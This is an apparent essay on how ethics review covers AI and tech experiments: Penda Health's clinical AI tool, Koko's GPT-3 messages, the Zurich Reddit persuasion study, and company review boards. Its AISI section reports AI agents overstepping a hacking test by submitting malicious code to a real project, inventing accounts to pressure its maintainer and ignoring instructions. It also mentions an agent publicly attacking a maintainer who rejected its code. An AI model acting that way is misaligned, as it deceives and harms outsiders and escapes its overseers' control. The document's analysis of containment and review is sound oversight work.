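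The OpenAI studies give this reply some support. The trial with MIT had an outside IRB, explicit consent and preregistered hypotheses, and Harvard's board looked at an analysis that OpenAI could have done without the board. The Facebook case gives it less support, because publication with Cornell exposed the experiment to public criticism two years later, too late to help the people in it. The reply also assumes that a partner's scrutiny covers the part of the study that needs it, but it did not cover the ordinary users whose emotional conversations OpenAI classified.

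Universities could close much of the gap without a change in federal law by requiring review whenever their researchers help design an experiment on a company's users, even if those researchers never touch the data. Some companies would then choose to work alone, and the public would learn less about what they do. But a professor who helps design an experiment on 689,003 people has more influence over their treatment than one who mails them a questionnaire, and it is odd that only the questionnaire needs IRB review. Journals could take the easier step of asking for a statement of who reviewed each part of a joint study, including the parts the company did alone.

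## An AI tool in Kenyan clinics: quality improvement or research

Hospitals often change how they work and then check whether the change helped. If the aim is to improve their own services, this counts as quality improvement, which usually doesn't need IRB review under the Common Rule. In early 2025, Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, gave an AI tool to half of its clinicians and compared their mistakes with those of the other half. OpenAI, whose model powered the tool, paid for the study. Its authors call it quality improvement, although it looks a lot like a randomized trial.

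### The rollout at Penda Health

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit. If it finds a moderate problem, it shows a yellow bell that the clinician can ignore. If it finds a serious one, it opens a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision. Penda's clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as interns.

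Penda randomly assigned clinicians within each of 15 clinics to work with or without the tool. From January 30 to April 18, 2025, 57 clinicians had it and 49 did not. The abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, though the two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main period, which began on March 1, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

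AI Consult also led clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the paperwork instead of the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60 percent of patients didn't respond.

Although the study was called quality improvement, it went through ethics review. The Ethical and Scientific Review Committee of AMREF Health Africa, a Nairobi-based health organization, approved it, as did Nairobi County and Kenya's Ministry of Health and Digital Health Agency. The National Commission for Science, Technology and Innovation issued a research license. One coauthor worked for Nairobi County, which is a potential conflict of interest, but the county was only one of several bodies that approved the study.

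Patients learned about research through Penda's general consent form, which covers follow-up calls and the use of data without identifiers. The AMREF committee decided patients didn't need to give separate consent for this study. It reasoned that the data were routine and had no identifiers, and that the research didn't change the care patients would have received during the rollout. Patients could withdraw their data until 15 days after the study ended, but none did.

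Patients had agreed to the general form in 40,745 of the 52,409 eligible visits. Refusing kept a patient's records out of the study, but it didn't affect which clinician the patient saw or whether that clinician had the tool.

### How regulators separate improvement from research

HHS's published answers about quality improvement aren't binding and predate the 2018 revision of the Common Rule, but they still reflect OHRP's general thinking. According to HHS, most quality improvement is not research, but a project can be both. Hospitals that adopt a procedure already known to reduce prescription errors, then check whether errors have fallen, aren't doing research. But a clinic may be doing research if it introduces an untested treatment partly to gather scientific evidence of how well it works. HHS calls the intent to publish "an insufficient criterion" for deciding whether a project is research.

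NIH's *QA/QI vs. Research* (2026), which the National Institutes of Health updated in March, explains how the agency's own IRB office makes these decisions. Together with HHS's answers, it suggests five things to look at:

- Quality improvement aims to make a particular service meet an accepted standard, while research aims to answer a question that matters elsewhere too.
- Staff adapt a quality improvement project as they go. Researchers usually hold to a fixed protocol so that they can interpret the result.
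- Random assignment suggests research, especially when its purpose is to make a comparison more reliable.
- Quality improvement directly benefits the service that carries it out. Research may mainly benefit people in the future.
- Publication is compatible with both.

NIH's guidance is inconsistent about random assignment. It says a project's design doesn't necessarily separate research from quality improvement, but it also tells staff to treat a project as research if they randomize participants to get a more reliable comparison. One of its examples counts as research any comparison in which some providers deliberately get an intervention and others don't, whether or not the choice is random.

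### Applying the criteria to Penda

| Criterion | Evidence for quality improvement | Evidence for research |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Penda wanted fewer errors in its own clinics | The authors wanted to help other health systems adopt such tools |
| Fixed protocol | Penda changed the prompts and software during the first month, then began coaching clinicians | The main comparison started after that month and used blinded raters |
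| Random assignment | A gradual rollout has to start with some clinicians | Half of the clinicians in each clinic went without the tool for comparison |
| Who benefits | Penda's patients | Patients elsewhere, and OpenAI |
| Intent to publish | Compatible | Compatible |

The coaching is the best evidence that the project was quality improvement. When Penda found that clinicians were ignoring good advice from the tool, it coached them to act on it, as a well-run clinic should. A researcher who only wanted to measure the tool's effect might have left them alone. But Penda wasn't introducing an established practice. Before the rollout, it had audited 100 cases handled with an earlier version of the tool and found no harmful advice, which doesn't show that patients benefit.

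Under HHS's approach, the study was probably both quality improvement and research. SACHRP considers testing an AI tool intended for wider use to be research, which would lead to the same conclusion. The Common Rule didn't apply to a Kenyan study funded by OpenAI, but a US hospital running the same study with a federal grant would have needed to ask whether the study involved human subjects.

Korom and colleagues describe the rollout as Penda's quality improvement practice and the study as separate research on the resulting records. If the researchers only analyzed routine records without identifiers, the study may have had no human subjects. But the rollout and the study were hard to separate. Ten of the 18 authors worked at Penda, and the ethics approval has a 2024 reference number, which suggests that planning for the study began before the rollout.

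The clinicians also fit the definition of human subjects more easily than the patients do. Penda changed their working conditions, measured their errors, and told those with the tool how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their colleagues. Korom and colleagues report getting written consent from clinicians for an anonymous survey, but not for the random assignment. An IRB would have wanted to know whether an employee could refuse the assignment.

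### Warnings that nobody saw

AI Consult also ran in the background, in what Penda called "shadow mode", for clinicians who didn't have access to it. The software logged the alerts it would have shown them so that Penda could compare the two groups.

In one of those visits, the software raised several red alerts about a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat without showing them to the clinician. The patient died. Korom and colleagues count this among three cases in the group without the tool where visible alerts might have prevented a lapse in care. An infant in the group with the tool also died, early in the rollout, when red alerts didn't always appear on the screen.

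Two deaths don't show whether the tool saves lives. The AMREF committee was also right that the patient with chest pain received the care Penda would have given without the tool. But by running the tool silently, Penda created a record of possible emergencies that no clinician was reading. Penda reviewed safety reports quickly, but only after something had gone wrong. Showing every alert would have ruined the comparison, but a reviewer could reasonably have asked in advance for someone to check only the alerts that suggested immediate danger, which would have affected few visits.

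### The same tool in a clinical trial

A formal trial of almost the same tool began at Penda on April 22, 2025, four days after the rollout ended. The global health nonprofit PATH (2025) had announced this "Phase 3 randomized controlled trial" in March, while the quality improvement study was still running. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that the trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers.

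The same AMREF committee approved both studies, but people in the trial had more protection:

| | Quality improvement study | Clinical trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' consent | General form for research data | Written consent to the trial, including notice of the AI tool |
| Clinicians' consent | Written consent for the survey | Written consent to take part |
| Safety monitoring | Penda's own reporting process | Independent board that could recommend stopping |
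| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

Follow-up calls justify some of the difference. In the trial, research assistants called patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, whereas the earlier study relied on calls that Penda made anyway. But patients had mainly the same experience in both studies. They saw a clinician who either did or didn't have AI Consult.

The trial also shows that asking patients for consent was feasible. Only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients declined to take part. The Common Rule lets an IRB waive consent for minimal-risk research only if, among other conditions, the researchers couldn't practicably do the work without a waiver. An IRB might still have granted a waiver for the larger study, because asking everyone would have required many more research assistants. Telling patients nothing specific about the tool would have been harder to justify, since a poster or a sentence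 at reception would have taken little effort.

The results were less impressive than the earlier error rates. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favored the tool but was also compatible with no benefit. Reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR in *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

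Another study of the tool, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), found that in 8 percent of visits it fully removed a risk that was in the clinician's original notes. Clinicians adopted harmful and helpful suggestions at different rates, and the study called for prospective trials. All of this supports treating the 2025 rollout as a test of an unproven tool.

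### Koko's messages from GPT-3

Koko, a nonprofit that lets people in distress get support from other users online, ran a much less formal test. For a few days in October 2022, people answering messages could have OpenAI's GPT-3 draft a reply, which they could edit, send or reject. Koko's cofounder Rob Morris announced on Twitter in January 2023 that about 4,000 people had received support this way, in some 30,000 messages. He said recipients rated the AI-assisted messages more highly than those written by people alone, and response times fell by half.

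Morris also wrote that the approach failed when "people" learned that a machine had helped write the messages. Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived its users. In *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, Morris told Gizmodo that "people" meant himself and his team, and that the messages carried a label saying Koko's bot had helped write them. But Koko's introduction on the chat platform Discord promised to connect users with "real people who truly get you", so some users may well have missed or misunderstood the label.

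In Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023), Morris argued that a university would have classed the test as exempt research because it added no risk, deceived nobody and collected no identifying information. According to Edwards, in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*, Morris also said the test would be exempt from consent requirements because there was no plan to publish it.

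Koko probably didn't need an IRB, because the Common Rule doesn't cover a private organization's test that has no federal support, as stated in a correction to Edwards' article. Morris gave other reasons, which are weak. HHS rejects his argument about publication, and an anonymous person can still be a human subject if researchers interact with them. The exemption for benign behavioral interventions covers only adults who agree in advance, and Koko also serves teenagers. It would also be hard to assume that nobody in distress would be upset to learn that a machine had written a comforting message.

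Koko had consulted Stony Brook University's IRB about another study, *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr*. In that study, people who searched the social network Tumblr for terms such as "self-harm" received a message from Koko's bot offering help. After the consultation, the researchers classified the study as not involving human subjects because it was an anonymous program evaluation. That conclusion is easier to defend if Koko was providing the service anyway and the researchers only analyzed the records.

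In response to the GPT-3 test, Luke Stark of Western University told Vice that deceiving potentially vulnerable people should raise red flags. Linguist Emily Bender said that anyone experimenting with mental health support needs a clear research question and an ethical review first. Psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that people offering something outside standard care should "overly disclose" what they are doing. The label partly addresses the complaint about deception, and a person could check each message before sending it, but neither addresses the complaint that nobody independent had reviewed the plan. Morris later said that Koko's clinical advisory board would discuss IRB approval for future work.

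By the usual criteria, Koko's test looks less like research than Penda's. Helpers chose when to use GPT-3, so there was no random assignment, and Koko stopped when its team disliked the results. These features made the test less informative but no safer. The criteria measure how seriously an organization is trying to produce general knowledge, so a careless test on vulnerable people can score low on them.

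### Testing a safety change on chatbot users

AI companies face a similar problem when they change how a chatbot responds to someone who seems suicidal. Suppose a chatbot gives the number of a crisis line and declines to discuss the subject further, and the company wants to know whether it would be better to give the number and keep talking. For two weeks, the company randomly gives the new response to half of the users whose messages suggest distress, then compares how many in each group call the crisis line and how many later say they feel worse.

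Several features of the company's test are consistent with quality improvement. The company can point to an immediate purpose, making its own product safer. Its users would benefit directly from a better response, and the company may not intend to publish anything. If early results are bad, it will presumably change the response or end the test.

Under NIH's approach, random assignment makes the company's work look more like research, but that approach doesn't transfer well to software. Companies routinely randomize trivial changes, such as the color of a button. Treating all such tests as research would overwhelm IRBs and could encourage companies to stop using control groups. If a company doesn't know which response to a suicidal user is better, switching everyone at once exposes more people to a possible mistake and makes the mistake harder to notice.

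It is more useful to ask, as HHS does, whether the intervention is untested. Replacing an outdated crisis number and checking that the new one appears is quality improvement. Keeping a suicidal person talking to a chatbot is a new intervention with uncertain effects, and learning what they are would interest every company with a chatbot. If the company running the test designed it partly to learn those effects, it is also doing research.

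If the test were federally funded, it would be difficult to exempt. Some users would be minors, most wouldn't have agreed in advance, and nobody could promise that the intervention was harmless. An IRB could waive consent only if it found the risk minimal, which is hard to judge for people who may be suicidal. Asking for consent during a crisis would also be a bad idea. The company could instead ask all adult users beforehand whether they would take part in tests of emotional support, which fits the opt-in principle that OpenAI researchers proposed for experiments on well-being.

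A company testing new software to detect distress would also face Penda's problem with hidden alerts. If it ran the new detector silently on the control group to see whom the old one misses, it would have a list of people who may be in danger and are getting no special response. The company should decide before the test which of those warnings it will act on and when it will give everyone the better system.

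A privately funded company could do all this without IRB review under the Common Rule, unless it worked with a university engaged in the research.

### When the FDA requires IRB review

US drug and device law can require IRB review even when a company funds a study entirely by itself. NIH's *Research Involving Super Intelligence*, whose title uses federal agencies' current term for AI, explains when this applies. Software may be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease. A study of such software's safety or effectiveness may be a clinical investigation of a device, which FDA rules require an IRB to review. If the device poses a significant risk, the sponsor generally also needs the FDA's permission to begin.

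NIH interprets the FDA's regulations as treating data about a person much like a blood sample, so it expects IRB review for some AI studies that use only de-identified records, including while the model is being trained. Under the Common Rule, the same studies might not involve human subjects.

Congress excluded some software from the definition of a device, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle without referring to a disease. Software that advises clinicians is excluded if it meets all of these conditions:

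- it does not analyze medical images or signals from diagnostic devices;
- it displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines;
- it gives its recommendations to a health professional;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

AI Consult would probably meet the first three conditions in the United States, because it reads typed notes and advises clinicians. The fourth is harder to meet, because the reason the tool gives for an alert may not reflect how the language model produced it, and a busy clinician has little time to check. If AI Consult failed that condition, an American company testing it would need IRB review even if it called the study quality improvement. Kenya's device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that the tool was outside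 its scope, according to Agweyu and colleagues.

Koko couldn't have relied on the exclusion for clinical advice, because its helpers weren't acting as health professionals. It would have had to argue that it offered general emotional support and didn't claim to treat any condition. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot could make the same argument about how the chatbot responds to users in distress, but a company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression could not. That company would probably need IRB review before testing a new version on patients.

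## People who never agreed to take part

Penda's patients and Koko's users had at least gone to the organization that was testing something on them, but other people become part of a study without approaching anyone. In the winter of 2024–25, a team from the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with users of a Reddit forum who thought they were talking to people. In July 2026, an AI model under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Neither the Reddit users nor the maintainer had consented. The Common Rule didn't bind either institution, but if it had, it would probably have protected the Reddit users and not the maintainer.

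### Arguing with machines on r/changemyview

On the forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Anyone whose mind changes can award the successful commenter a mark called a delta. The deltas form a public record of who persuaded whom, which makes the forum attractive to researchers who study persuasion.

The Zurich team posted from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700 comments on a forum with over 3.8 million members. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes accounts with invented identities, including a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counselor,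 and a Black critic of the Black Lives Matter movement.

For some of the replies, another AI model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, so that the argument could suit them. In their instructions for this step, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

A researcher read each comment before it was posted, to keep out anything harmful or unethical. This was a real safeguard, but it also means that a researcher approved the comment from the invented assault survivor.

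PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports the study's headline result, that AI posts were three to six times more persuasive than human ones. The team compared how often its comments and those of the forum's ordinary commenters earned a delta, which shows only that someone said they had changed their mind. It didn't randomly assign posts to a human or a machine, and many ordinary commenters write one quick line and leave. The result is decent evidence that AI can match human commenters in this setting, but the three-to-six-times figure deserves little weight.

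### An ethics committee that could only advise

The ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had looked at the project in April 2024. The university later told reporters that the committee had considered the study exceptionally challenging. The committee had advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and fully follow the platform's rules. The team told users nothing during the experiment, and it broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments.

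The team could do this because the committee's assessments are recommendations, and the university holds researchers responsible for how they carry out a project. Some Swiss ethics committees do have legal power to stop a study. The Human Research Act requires researchers to get approval from a cantonal committee, but it covers only research on human diseases and on the structure and function of the human body. A trial of whether a chatbot relieves depression would need that approval, but an experiment on people's opinions does not, even if it is very upsetting. The Common Rule covers both medical and social research, so an IRB with jurisdiction over the Zurich study could have rejected it.

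The forum's moderators also reported that the team had switched from the values-based arguments the committee had reviewed to personalized ones without consulting the committee again. Under the Common Rule, researchers may not change an approved study without the IRB's agreement, except to remove an immediate hazard.

### What the researchers said in their defense

The researchers argued that their study was a safety measure. They said anyone could already use language models to manipulate elections or spread hatred, so society needed to know how persuasive the models are in real settings. The test, they said, worked only if people didn't know about it. They apologized for breaking the forum's rules but maintained that the subject was important enough to justify it.

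The Zurich team could have learned something similar in less intrusive ways. According to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, the moderators pointed to an OpenAI experiment that used an offline archive of the same forum, and said they had helped more than a dozen research teams before. AISI's own persuasion studies used paid volunteers. But these designs measure something slightly different. A volunteer paid to chat with an AI isn't in the same frame of mind as someone who has posted a sincere opinion and is reading the replies, and the Zurich team was right that the difference could matter.

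The need for a natural setting doesn't justify everything the team did in it. The team could have posted plain arguments without claiming to be anyone in particular, and still used the deltas to measure whether those arguments worked. The false survivor and the false counselor may have been realistic, since people do lie online, but the team needed them only if it was testing whether invented suffering persuades people, which is a much harder experiment to defend.

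### After the disclosure

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and Ho (2025) reports that they called this "part of a disclosure step". The moderators complained to the university and asked it to stop publication. On April 26, the moderators told the whole forum in a post that described "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*.

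Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but had warned the principal investigator. The university first told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university changed course within days, saying that the results would not be published and that it was investigating. The faculty's committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

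Withholding the paper denies the researchers a reward and may deter others. It does not help the users, and newspapers had already reported the main finding.

### Would an IRB have waived consent?

If an American university had run the same experiment with a federal grant, the users who received replies would have been human subjects under the contact limb of the definition, because the researchers communicated with them, changed what they saw for research and analyzed whether it changed their minds. This would be true even though software wrote the comments, since the team chose the threads and approved each reply. The status of other people who joined those threads is less certain. Membership in the forum alone would not have made the rest of its 3.8 million members subjects.

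The private-information part of the definition fits less well because the posts were public. The profiles are arguably an exception, since the rule also covers an investigator who "generates" identifiable private information. A guess at someone's ethnicity and hometown might count if the team could readily identify the person behind the username.

No exemption would have been available. The one for benign behavioral interventions requires adults who agree in advance, and Reddit admits teenagers. The team would therefore have needed an IRB to waive consent, which a board may do if a study meets all five conditions in section 46.116(f):

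| Condition | The Zurich experiment |
|---|---|
| The risk to subjects is no more than minimal | Arguable for plain arguments, doubtful for false survivors and counselors |
| The researchers couldn't practicably do the research without the waiver | Probably met for a test in a natural setting |
| If the research uses identifiable private information, it couldn't practicably use the information in another form | Matters only if the profiles count as such information |
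| The waiver won't adversely affect subjects' rights and welfare | Doubtful, since users had joined a forum that barred undisclosed AI |
| Where appropriate, subjects get more information afterwards | Weak, because the team told the moderators and left them to tell everyone else |

The first condition is the hardest to judge. It compares a study's risks with those of daily life, and people on Reddit ordinarily encounter strangers who lie to them. If a board approved a deception for that reason, it would have to accept almost any deception already common online. It is better to consider what harm a particular lie could do. A false claim about tax policy wastes a reader's time, but someone who has been assaulted might confide in a commenter posing as a fellow survivor.

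An IRB could reasonably have waived consent for a milder study that used no invented identities, did no profiling and messaged each affected user at the end. It could also have required the moderators' permission. Moderators can't consent for millions of strangers, but they know the forum and can refuse a study, which no one outside the Zurich team was in a position to do.

### A software maintainer and a test of a machine

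In July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure how well AI models can hack. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models, in which an agent had to solve a security challenge on its own. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the most the models could do.

In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer noticed and refused. The behavior began on July 25. AISI's security staff detected unusual traffic on July 28 and shut down the evaluation within about an hour.

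AISI reported in August that it had found no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had had a limited effect. By October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) stated without qualification that no real-world harm was caused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs "impacted real people and organizations". The two accounts are compatible if harm means damage to software or data. But the maintainer had to spend time fending off invented people. Research ethics has long treated deceiving someone as a wrong even when it does no measurable damage, so by that standard "no harm" is an incomplete description.

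AISI told the people affected sooner and more directly than the Zurich team did. Before publishing its report on August 4, it worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to notify the users the agent had dealt with and remove what the agent had left behind. It also contacted other affected parties.

AISI also paused its riskiest hacking tests. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute resumed most evaluation around the start of October, after tightening controls on internet access, starting to monitor tests as they run and reassessing how it designs them. Anthropic confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests.

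### Affected but not studied

If the Common Rule had bound AISI, the test would probably have counted as research, because it was a systematic evaluation meant to improve how models are measured. But the maintainer would probably not have been a human subject. AISI's staff did not contact the maintainer or intend the agent to do so, so the part of the definition that covers contact is hard to apply. Researchers shouldn't be able to escape the rule by using software to contact people. Even if the agent's messages count as AISI's, though, AISI wanted to learn about the model, and the maintainer's refusal was recorded as the reason the attack failed.

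The private-information limb also covers little here. The agent had researched the project's maintainers, so AISI's logs contained information about identifiable people, but work on a public software project is mostly public. If a researcher analyzed private messages along with the names, however, she would have human subjects on SACHRP's reading, even if she were interested only in the machine. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that only a small number of researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the full transcripts for the October investigation, and that a larger group had versions with sensitive details removed. They simulated all their follow-up experiments, so nobody outside received another message.

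If AISI had wanted to know how often maintainers fall for fake accounts, sending the same messages to the same maintainer would have made that person a human subject. Even then, a review board might not have recognized this. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to the volunteers who maintain the Linux kernel, to see whether bad code could get through. The researchers said they were studying the process of accepting changes rather than the individuals, and the university's IRB decided that this was not human subjects research. The maintainers were furious. In April 2021, a leading Linux developer announced a ban on contributions from the university, and the researchers withdrew their paper. The board's decision relies on a strained reading of the word "about", because the process consisted of people deciding whether to trust a stranger.

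### Why IRBs mostly leave bystanders out

Research ethics has always given third parties some consideration. The Belmont Report says that research can affect subjects' families and society at large, but that risks to the immediate subject will normally carry special weight. Medical researchers have practical reasons to think about outsiders, since a volunteer deliberately infected with a virus can pass it on to a flatmate. Britain's Economic and Social Research Council asks the researchers it funds to minimize harm to individuals and society, not just to participants.

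The Common Rule is narrower, because section 46.111 requires an IRB to weigh risks "to subjects", and without a subject the board has no jurisdiction. The rule covers a third party mainly when the research collects data about that person. Around 2000, federal overseers suspended research at Virginia Commonwealth University, partly because a survey of twins had asked a woman about her father's health and he had objected. The regulators were concerned that the father might himself be a human subject, and were not proposing to protect relatives in general.

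There are sensible reasons for the limit. Researchers have a special duty to their subjects because they choose them and do things to them on purpose, and getting consent is a workable way to meet that duty. Researchers can't get consent from everyone an experiment might affect. If a board had to consider all possible bystanders, it could block nearly any study by imagining a long enough chain of events.

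These reasons are weaker when the bystanders are close to the research. The instruction to ignore the long-range effects of applying knowledge doesn't cover them, because when an agent deceives a maintainer on the third day of a test, the deception is an immediate effect of doing the research. An IRB that already has jurisdiction over a study could raise such a risk, and a good one would. But AISI's test had no human subjects, so it didn't fall under a board's jurisdiction. AISI has its own reviewers for experiments on people, but a test of a machine may never reach them.

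### Containment, computer misuse law or another committee

One view is that ethics review is the wrong tool for a security failure, because an agent that can't reach the outside world can't harass anyone there, whether or not a committee has reviewed the study. The Australian government's November 2026 guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, takes this approach. It tells organizations to work out how an agent could misuse its access, limit its permissions and rehearse an emergency shutdown, and warns them not to rely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards.

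The warning is well founded, because telling an agent to leave outsiders alone is not enough. In simulated replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 kept attacking in three of 25 runs even though its notes told it not to.

Containment would also have protected outsiders better than a committee in several similar cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. Each test was planned without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected the model. A committee reading the plans would have seen no outsiders at risk and approved them.

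AISI's case was different because the internet access was deliberate. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". A reviewer outside the team can catch this kind of mistake by asking each time who the model might reach online and why a simulation wouldn't do. AISI now says that its teams must actively justify internet access. It would be better still if they had to justify it to someone with the authority to refuse.

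Simulation will often be the right choice. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) investigated the same kind of misconduct in another model without taking any action in the real world. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its results were fabricated, so it may behave differently when the targets are real. Evaluators will be tempted to conclude that some tests work only on the open internet, just as the Zurich team concluded that its experiment worked only on people who didn't know about it. Both may be right about the method, but someone other than the researchers should decide whether the findings would justify imposing on strangers.

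Computer misuse law is a poor substitute for that decision. It generally punishes people who knowingly or intentionally get into systems without permission. An evaluator who didn't expect an agent to attack anyone may lack the necessary state of mind, though this will be harder to claim after the incidents of 2026, and an agent can't be prosecuted. Much of what happened to the maintainer wasn't a break-in, because anyone may propose a change to a public project, and creating fake accounts to support it may break only the website's terms of service. The law also applies only after the event. The Record reported that the incidents had raised questions about liability, disclosure standards and containment.

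An ordinary IRB would not be well suited to this either. Its members usually know more about consent forms than network controls, and evaluators run too many tests for a board to review each one. Biosafety committees are a better model. Under the National Institutes of Health's guidelines for work with engineered genetic material, an institution's committee needs the expertise to judge the experiment and at least two outside members who represent the surrounding community. It considers people who might be exposed, whether or not anyone is studying them. A committee for agent tests could similarly include an experienced maintainer of public software to represent people the tests might affect.

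Such a committee would need to review only tests in which an agent can reach outsiders, and it could approve a standard setup once instead of approving every run. It should ask who is watching the agent, who can stop it and how anyone affected will find out. It would also need the power to refuse, because the Zurich team was free to disregard its committee's good advice. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI wants to help develop shared technical practice and is not seeking to mandate requirements.

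No form of research review would cover agents that people release outside a study. Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected an autonomous agent's code, and the agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. His experience was much like that of the maintainer in AISI's test, but nobody was running an evaluation, so a committee would have had no study to review.

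## Review boards inside technology and AI companies

No IRB reviewed Facebook's News Feed experiment. The company responded to criticism by creating its own review process, though no federal rule required one. Microsoft had started a research ethics program the year before, and Google DeepMind set up a committee in 2019. All three borrowed from the IRB model, but each company decides which studies to review, who reviews them and how much to tell the public about the decisions.

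### Facebook's committee of five

Facebook, now called Meta, announced its research review process in October 2014. According to Fortune's *Facebook changing research methods after controversial mood study* (2014), Mike Schroepfer, then the chief technology officer, wrote that the company should have considered ways to do the research without an experiment, and that the mood study would have benefited from review by a wider and more senior group. The new process covered internal experiments as well as research the company might publish. Studies of particular groups, or of deeply personal subjects such as emotions, would get an "enhanced" review.

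A bioethics blog at Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center (2014) replied that nobody could judge this promise without knowing who the reviewers were, how they worked and when they would waive consent. It also pointed out that more review is not always better, since ethics committees sometimes block important research and sometimes approve bad studies.

In 2016, Facebook employees Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva described the company's internal research review process in a law journal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process* summarizes their account of a standing committee of five employees, including experts in law, ethics, communications and policy. A communications expert can help a team explain its study to the public. But that expert usually looks for risks to the company's reputation, and a study can harm users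 without damaging that reputation.

Most proposals did not have to go to the five-member committee. According to Facebook (2016), the research lead submits a proposal to the group if it focuses on a particular population or a deeply personal topic, and may submit any other proposal. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's rules for experimenting on you* adds that senior managers decided whether a proposal got a quick review or went to the committee. Jackman said that university boards would generally exempt much of the kind of research Facebook did, and gave a suicide prevention program as an example of work that needed more review. The committee weighed risks against benefits and considered whether a study was consistent with how users expected Facebook to use their information.

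According to a Benton Institute summary of press coverage, managers could approve some proposals themselves, and the committee could consult outside experts. Facebook declined to name the committee's five members.

The News Feed experiment was about emotions, so under these rules it should have gone to the committee. But a manager would first have had to recognize it as a study of emotions rather than another adjustment to the feed. A manager who wants the results has much the same conflict of interest as a professor who declares her own study exempt.

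### Microsoft's registered board

In the talk *Disrupting IRB*, Tsai (2015) described a new ethics framework and submission system at Microsoft Research. The lab designed both around the needs of researchers who study behavior online, because industry labs don't have the federal requirements that universities do and may have no review process at all.

Microsoft Research's page *Ethics Review Program & IRB* dates the program to 2013. The program offers Microsoft's teams guidance, training and reviews, and supports an IRB registered with OHRP since 2017. Registration puts a board on a federal list and makes it eligible to review federally funded studies, but it doesn't certify the board's quality or bring Microsoft's privately funded research under the Common Rule. When the board reviews a federally funded study, it must meet the rule's membership requirements, including at least one member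 with no other tie to Microsoft. The page gives the registration numbers but not the members' names.

The program covers "academic research" involving people or their data, which probably excludes most product testing. Suppose a Microsoft scientist wants to know whether a friendlier assistant makes people trust wrong answers. Her experiment falls within the program's stated scope if she plans to write a paper, but the same experiment may fall outside it if a product team runs it to decide which version to sell, even though the users would face the same risk. The Common Rule's definition of research doesn't depend on publication in this way.

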